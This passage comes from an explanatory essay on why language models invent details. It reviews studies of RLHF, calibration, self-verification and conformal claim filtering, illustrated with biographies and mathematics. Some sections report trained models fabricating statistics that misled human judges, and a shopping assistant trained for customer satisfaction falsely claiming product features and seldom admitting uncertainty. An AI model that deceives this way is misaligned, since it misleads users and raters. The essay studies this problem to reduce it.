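| Programs | passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. On the stories, they fabricated evidence before and after training, but people found the later fabrications more convincing. In one response about open-access publishing, the trained model invented economic statistics, and the person judging it wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

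Training also made the wrong arguments more coherent and their causal fallacies harder to spot. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. The change is unusually direct evidence that coherence can hide a fabrication, but it doesn't show that coherence caused the fabrication, since the model also invented evidence before training.

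The experiment has serious flaws, according to a critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The critics inspected the code and found that both story reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. The model in training received a story cut off after a few hundred tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

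They then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50 percent. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, it learned to do little better than chance, although the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The cuts therefore explain most of the failure to learn, but the new model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference in behaviour.

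The critics repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also reported a reply from the original researchers, who consider limited information a realistic part of human evaluation.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. But the flawed setup resembles a common situation in long-form writing. A rater who reads that Doug Sheehan was "exposed to the entertainment industry from a young age" has no record of his childhood to check, just as the reward models had no story. Training under these conditions doesn't reward accuracy and can reward answers that only sound accurate. When the reward model could see the story, accuracy improved. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and far less likely to mislead people when they were wrong.

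### Does the phone support 5G?

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a model whose input showed exactly which facts were missing. Llama-3-8B, a small model, played a shopping assistant that received a table of product features and answered a customer who wanted one of them, such as 5G support. The table confirmed the feature in a third of the 3,600 scenarios, ruled it out in another third, and had no entry for it in the rest. One version of the model had been trained with RLHF to increase customers' immediate satisfaction.

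The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the entry was missing, the untrained model's answers acknowledged the uncertainty 62.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for the trained model. The change in reward, not the need for coherence, explains this drop. "I don't know whether it supports 5G" is as fluent and coherent as "It supports 5G", and training didn't increase the text's need for a feature.

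Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased false claims most when the truth was unknown. That is correct if the increase is measured in odds, but the rate of false claims rose about fourfold when the entry for a feature was missing and almost sixfold when the entry ruled the feature out. Missing information gives a model more room to invent details, but this model also contradicted information it had.

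To find out whether the model had become confused or merely careless about the truth, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts. They treated the probability of its first token as its belief $p$, and recorded whether its response to the customer asserted the fact ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$). Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them. Consistent lying also gives a value near 0, because a liar's claims depend on beliefs too. The index rose by 0.285 after training, and Liang and colleagues infer that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had lost track of it.

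That would be a cost to honesty in the strict sense, since the model had information that the customer needed. But the inference treats a first-token probability in a quiz as a belief, and the model may compute something different when it writes a sales pitch. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. In *Output first*, Wyatt argues that accounts of language models should drop this approach and focus on the quality of what the models produce. Wyatt was responding to an earlier philosophical paper, but the objection also applies to the index. The 5G claims are false whether or not the objection is right.

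Liang and colleagues report that unverified claims rose by 55.6 percent in the shopping scenarios, but by only 9.4 percent across a broader set of assistant roles and 4.2 percent on political questions. These figures rely on a language model's labels, and people agreed on such labels only slightly more often than chance. The counts of false feature claims are more trustworthy because the right answer was in the table. But results from a small model trained to please shoppers are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot invents a motive in a biography.

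### Does a model lose track of its own confidence?

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70 percent probability were right about 70 percent of the time. Calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it doesn't measure whether the wording of a biography by GPT-4 was overconfident.

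A model can become less calibrated in the theorem's sense without becoming less honest. If post-training teaches it to write "I don't know" where most texts would give a date, its output matches the training text less well and $\delta$ can rise, but it makes fewer false statements. GPT-4's result compares confidence directly with accuracy, so the poorer calibration there means the model's confidence became a less useful guide to its accuracy.

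Information about what a model doesn't know can probably survive preference training without appearing in the model's text. Researchers found that a probe could pick out many of the names and dates fabricated by Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta had already given preference training.

A reward could encourage the model to report it. Suppose a model states a confidence $c$ with each answer and earns

$$y - (c - y)^2$$

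where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals $p$, and it is then $p^2$. For a motive with a 30 percent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, and a stated confidence of 0.95 loses about 0.33.

Because $p^2$ is never negative, this reward gives the model no reason to leave anything out. The model would still offer the motive, but the reader would know that it was a guess. Under the threshold penalty, the model would leave the motive out. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, among the proposals for expressing degrees of uncertainty, but they warn that stated probabilities can sound unnatural. Putting a percentage after every sentence of a life story would keep it honest but make it nearly unreadable.

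### Fluency or the reward?

Preference training also removes some false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of these, but they can rarely check details about a soap-opera actor's childhood. The same training could therefore reduce well-known falsehoods while still rewarding invented details of this kind.

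Changing the reward can increase or reduce fabrication while the text stays fluent. Rewarding accurate claims about molecules sharply reduced fabrication, yet the reasoning stayed fluent and did not get shorter, which suggests that fluency itself does not make models dishonest. Rewarding persuasion in the Old Bailey trials increased fabrication, and rewarding customer satisfaction made the shopping assistant much less likely to admit ignorance.

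Fluency affects ratings most when raters don't check the facts. A consistent argument with plausible statistics gets higher ratings than a muddled one, and if the statistics are invented and the rater can't tell, training strengthens the habit of inventing them. A rater who can check has a reason to mark the same argument down, however well it reads. So training reduces honesty mainly when unsupported claims aren't penalized, and coherence increases the reward for those claims.

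Improving accuracy has drawbacks too. The probe also removed about half of Llama's right answers, and some corrections for length made reward models worse at predicting when people wanted detail. The molecule result shows that a reward can sometimes avoid these drawbacks, at least where a program can check every claim.

A reward might also favour invented causes in particular, if raters like life stories that explain everything. The known biases towards length, jargon, vagueness and confidence don't show whether this happens, because a model can state a false date at the same length and with the same confidence as a false motive.

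## Can fabricated detail be removed without breaking the text?

Removing doubtful claims from a biography usually leaves a text that still reads smoothly, at least as judged by a language model, but is less informative. Removing doubtful steps from a mathematical argument is more likely to break it, because later steps often depend on the ones removed.

Removing invented details also tests the idea that models add them because a text needs them to hold together. If that idea is right, removing them should leave gaps. For example, a lawyer left her firm in 1994 and opened a bakery in 1995, and a model invents burnout as her reason for leaving. Deleting the burnout leaves the career change unexplained, but a reader can still follow the story.

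### Checking claims away from the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft. The model lists questions that would test the draft's facts, answers them, and then writes a corrected version. In their example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

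They compared several ways of answering the questions. In the simplest, the prompt includes the draft when the model answers. In another, each question gets a fresh prompt without the draft, so the model can't copy its earlier mistake. A third adds a step that compares each of these answers with the draft. The table shows the results for biographies by Llama 65B. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the precision.

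| Method | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Answers with the draft in view | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Separate answers | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Separate answers, then comparison | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft from the model added only 2.9 points, while the comparison step, which shows the model its draft, added 7.7. By these estimates, the full method removed about half of the unsupported claims but only half a supported claim per biography.

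Hiding the draft mattered more for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. Precision rose from 17 percent to 29 percent when the draft stayed in the prompt. With the draft hidden, it reached 36 percent when the model answered all the questions in one prompt, and 32 percent when it answered each question in a separate prompt.

These gains fit the snowballing experiments, in which GPT-4 rejected most of its own false evidence when asked about it separately. But a list of politicians has no story to keep consistent, so the gains show that a model tends to repeat what it has written, not that the false names were needed for coherence. The tests of the method also didn't measure how well the corrected biographies read. They all used one base model from 2023 that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so hiding the draft may help current models more or less.

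Invented motives are a harder case. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 paper, points out that a model with no outside information may confirm its own wrong answer. If burnout is the stock reason for leaving a law firm, the model may repeat it when asked again in a fresh prompt. Asking "Did she leave because of burnout?" could be worse, since Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated.

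Research agents can have the same problem even when a second agent checks the report. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it checks whether the report is consistent and misses errors made earlier.

### Deleting claims to reach a target

A program can also delete doubtful claims until the text meets a chosen standard, such as an 80 percent chance that everything left is true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They split a GPT-4 response into claims and scored each one by how many of five other responses to the same prompt also contained it. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to set the cut-off score for deletion.

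To set it, people check every claim in $n$ sample texts. For each text, the program finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims, however much further it is raised. It sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and, for an accepted error rate $\alpha$, picks the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine texts and an error rate of 0.2, that is the eighth. A new text of the same kind has a safe cut-off of its own, which nobody knows, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth of the nine known cut-offs is therefore 8 in 10, and in those cases every surviving claim is true.

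Mohri and Hashimoto tried removing fabricated detail from 50 biographies. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 25 to about 80 percent, but roughly half of all the claims were removed. For mathematics solutions, the share with no false claims rose by about 15 percentage points, and only a tenth of the claims were removed.

The filtered biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, lost his birth date, his birthplace and three award nominations, but it still describes his career. The biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian activist, lost its account of his party, his campaign to unite his native region with Romania, and his work as a historian. It kept only his years of birth and death, his nationality, his region and his occupation. The remaining text is coherent, but it hardly explains why he is notable.

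GPT-4 also rewrote the surviving claims as continuous prose, and the guarantee assumes that this step adds nothing. But if models invent details to make a text coherent, they should be expected to do so here. A model given only the facts that the lawyer left her firm in 1994 and opened a bakery in 1995 might connect them by writing that she left "to open a bakery", which adds a motive.

The guarantee has other limits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that it can fail when new prompts differ from the sample texts. They also point out that an empty response counts as correct. If a filter empties 60 of 100 responses and 10 of the other 40 contain an error, the usual score is 90 percent, but only 75 percent of the responses with any text are free of errors.

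Empty responses can be very common. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested six model-dataset combinations on questions that require facts from several documents.

| Target | Claims kept | Responses with any text left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
| 95% | 4–31% | 10–51% |

### When a deleted step strands the next

Deleting one claim can leave another without support. Take an argument in three steps, with a confidence score for each:

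1. Repairing the bridge cost $6 million (0.9).
2. The town had $4 million to spend (0.4).
3. The town therefore had to borrow $2 million (0.8).

With a cut-off of 0.5, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deletes the claim about the town's funds and keeps the one about the loan. The loan may be real, but the reader can no longer see where the $2 million comes from, and "therefore" no longer follows from anything.

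*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a geometry problem. A filter deleted one of two expressions for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which began "Setting these equal".

Their stricter standard requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims rest on which. For each cut-off tested, the program deletes the claims that score below it and everything that rests on them. The sample texts determine which cut-off to use. In the bridge example, deleting the claim about the town's funds also deletes the one about the loan, leaving only the cost of the repair.

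On competition mathematics, 90 percent of the filtered solutions met this standard with close to 80 percent of the claims kept, but only 64 percent of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer. The ordinary filter had the same rate, so the stricter one made the solutions easier to follow without making them less complete.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues then gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the blanks. When the model solved the problems from scratch, its error rate was 28 percent.

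| Accepted error rate | After ordinary filtering | After coherent filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 19% | 14% |

The model filled gaps much more accurately when the remaining steps made sense together. The two filters also kept different steps, so claims left without their supporting steps may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a solution that stops early is easier to complete correctly than one with missing steps in the middle.

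The stricter filter did not work for biographies. The graphs were nonsensical, with claims that depended on each other in a circle, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues conclude that biographies have no inherent structure of this kind. That conclusion is a little too strong, since some claims in ChatGPT's biographies did depend on earlier, unsupported ones. But most facts in a biography can stand alone, which makes it harder to argue that the text needs an invented one.

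A graph of deductions would also miss many of the links that matter for the coherence account. Readers would see the lawyer's burnout as the reason she left, but her departure doesn't follow logically from it, because many people with burnout stay in their jobs.

### Do shortened biographies still read well?

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether deletion leaves gaps. Llama-3.3-70B wrote biographies of people from a set of 682, and a program deleted low-scoring sentences without rewriting the rest. GPT-5.4 then rated, on an agreement scale, whether each biography covered the most important facts, read as coherent prose without abrupt jumps, and would satisfy a user.

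GPT-5.4 rated the shortened biographies as fluent and coherent even at strict targets, but their scores for completeness and helpfulness fell quickly. The filter removed many false sentences and the remaining text was still coherent, which is evidence against a strong version of the coherence account. The results fit better with the idea that models add details to make an answer seem complete.

The evidence has gaps. Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human ratings, and De Langis and colleagues found that models judge coherence unreliably. The prompt encouraged Llama to write brief clauses, which are easier to delete cleanly than long sentences with several dependent parts. A very short biography also has few transitions to break.

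The ratings also don't distinguish between sentences that gave a reason and sentences that gave a date. To test the coherence account, someone would have to delete equal numbers of false and true sentences from the same biographies and compare how much worse each version reads. If the false sentences make the text coherent, deleting them should make it read worse than deleting the true ones does.

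In mathematics, the same kind of deletion did break the text. Once the target reached about 60 percent, the filter left very many solutions incomplete.

Emmenegger and colleagues' own method leaves each text whole and chooses between drafts. The model writes 20 responses to a prompt, and the program multiplies the scores of the claims in each one:

$$S(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the confidence in claim $i$, assuming the earlier claims are true, and $K$ is the number of claims. The program keeps the drafts whose product passes a cut-off and picks one at random, and "I don't know" is always available as an alternative. Three claims with scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.73. If one of them is a doubtful motive with a score of 0.3, the product falls to 0.24. A draft without the motive is therefore much more likely to pass the cut-off, and nobody has to cut a sentence from it.

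The judge rated this method's answers as more complete and helpful than the shortened biographies at strict targets, but the method also produced more refusals. When refusals were included, the judge preferred the shortened biographies, though the researchers note that real users might not. The biographies the method produced were also slightly more likely to contain at least one false claim.

The method works only if the model sometimes writes a good draft without the doubtful detail, which shows that the detail wasn't necessary for coherence. If all 20 drafts contain a doubtful motive, the text might need one to connect the events, or the model might just have a strong habit of supplying one.

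### Deciding whether to continue

Another way to avoid breaking a text is to cut only from the end. Han and colleagues do this for image descriptions. In descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, the share of object mentions that were invented rose steadily from one sentence to the next:

| Position of the sentence | Invented object mentions |
|---|---|
| First | 4.1% |
| Second | 6.8% |
| Third | 9.7% |
| Fourth or later | 17.9% |

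Their program always keeps the first sentence. The score it uses to judge each later sentence $c$ is

$$E(c) = \ell(c \mid \text{picture}) - \ell(c \mid \text{blank input})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log probability of the sentence's tokens, given the text before it. A sentence about people enjoying a harbour might score close to zero, because it is about as likely with a blank input as with the picture. Because the program cuts everything from the first low score onward, the remaining text can't refer back to something missing, but it also loses any accurate sentences that came later.

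The program shortened 92 percent of the descriptions, reducing the average length from 3.3 sentences to 1.5. Han and colleagues argue that quality didn't suffer, because the shortened descriptions matched human captions better on standard tests. On SPICE, which compares objects, attributes and relationships, the score rose from 21.4 to 22.2. But the human captions in this dataset are short, so a shorter description can score better without being more useful. The researchers don't report how many real objects the program removed.

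The cruder method of keeping only the first sentence of every description would have left 4.1 percent of object mentions invented, compared with 5.8 percent under Han and colleagues' method. Their method keeps more text, but much of its improvement may come simply from ending descriptions earlier.

### Writing in pieces

Summarising a source in chunks and merging the results removed most of the drop in faithfulness at the end of Llama's summaries. Yang and colleagues found that the last fifth of ordinary summaries was 10.3 points less faithful than the average of the other four fifths, compared with 2.0 points in summaries merged from chunks.

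A summary whose faithfulness drops less at the end isn't necessarily better overall. The table shows faithfulness scores for summaries of roughly 7,000-token sources, with the average calculated from the five parts. Context-aware decoding, in the last row, favours words that the source makes more likely.

| Method | First fifth | Last fifth | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
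| Chunks, then merging | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Writing in chunks and context-aware decoding improved the average by the same amount. Writing in chunks repaired the ending, while context-aware decoding improved only the earlier parts.

If coherence drives fabrication, merging should be risky because the model has to connect passages it wrote separately. The higher scores don't suggest that this happened, but they cover all claims together, so a few invented transitions could go unnoticed. They also measure only faithfulness, not whether the merged summaries were harder to read or left out more of the source.

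### Saying what is unknown

A writer who doesn't know why something happened has several alternatives to inventing a reason. Suppose a dossier gives the dates when the lawyer left her firm and opened the bakery, but not her reasons.

| Approach | Sentence | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | She left the firm because of burnout and opened a bakery. | The reason has no support. |
| Deletion | She left the firm in 1994 and opened a bakery in 1995. | Readers may infer a link. |
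| Less specific claim | She left the firm for personal reasons and opened a bakery. | This is still an unsupported reason. |
| Hedge | She left the firm, perhaps because of burnout, and opened a bakery. | Readers may remember the guess as a fact. |
| Stated gap | She left the firm, for reasons the dossier does not give, and opened a bakery. | Readers still don't learn the reason. |

All five sentences are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't require the invented one. A biography full of acknowledged gaps would be tiresome to read, but one or two would do little harm.

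Making a claim less specific works well for places and dates. Mohri and Hashimoto use the example of Abraham Lincoln, who was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A model unsure of the farm can name the town or, if unsure of that too, the state. Each less specific answer is true whenever the more specific one is, and the reader loses only precision. In their experiments, however, they deleted claims instead of making them vaguer, so their results don't show how much usefulness vaguer claims would preserve.

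Making an invented motive vaguer seldom guarantees that it is true. If a model writes that a woman left her job because of burnout, changing this to "personal reasons" sounds more cautious, but it is still false if she left because the firm closed down. The only safe general statement may be that she left for some reason, which tells the reader nothing.

Hedging keeps a possible explanation in the text while marking it as a guess. In the study of students' bad days, asking for this kind of caution cut unsupported interpretation by more than a third, but that figure doesn't show whether the explanations remained useful. The usual methods of counting errors could also penalise hedges unfairly. If a program turns "perhaps because of burnout" into the claim "She left because of burnout", it counts a careful guess as an error.

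Emmenegger and colleagues' results on refusals don't establish how readers would respond to a text that marks a detail as unknown. Their judge saw responses stating that the model didn't know who the person was, and such responses are far less useful than a full biography with one missing motive.

A statement that information is missing also has to be true. A model that has been given the dossier can check whether the dossier includes a reason for the lawyer's decision. When writing from memory, the model can write that it has no information about the reason, but "nobody recorded her reasons" is a claim about every letter, interview and archive. That claim is itself a fabricated detail if the lawyer once explained her decision to a local newspaper.
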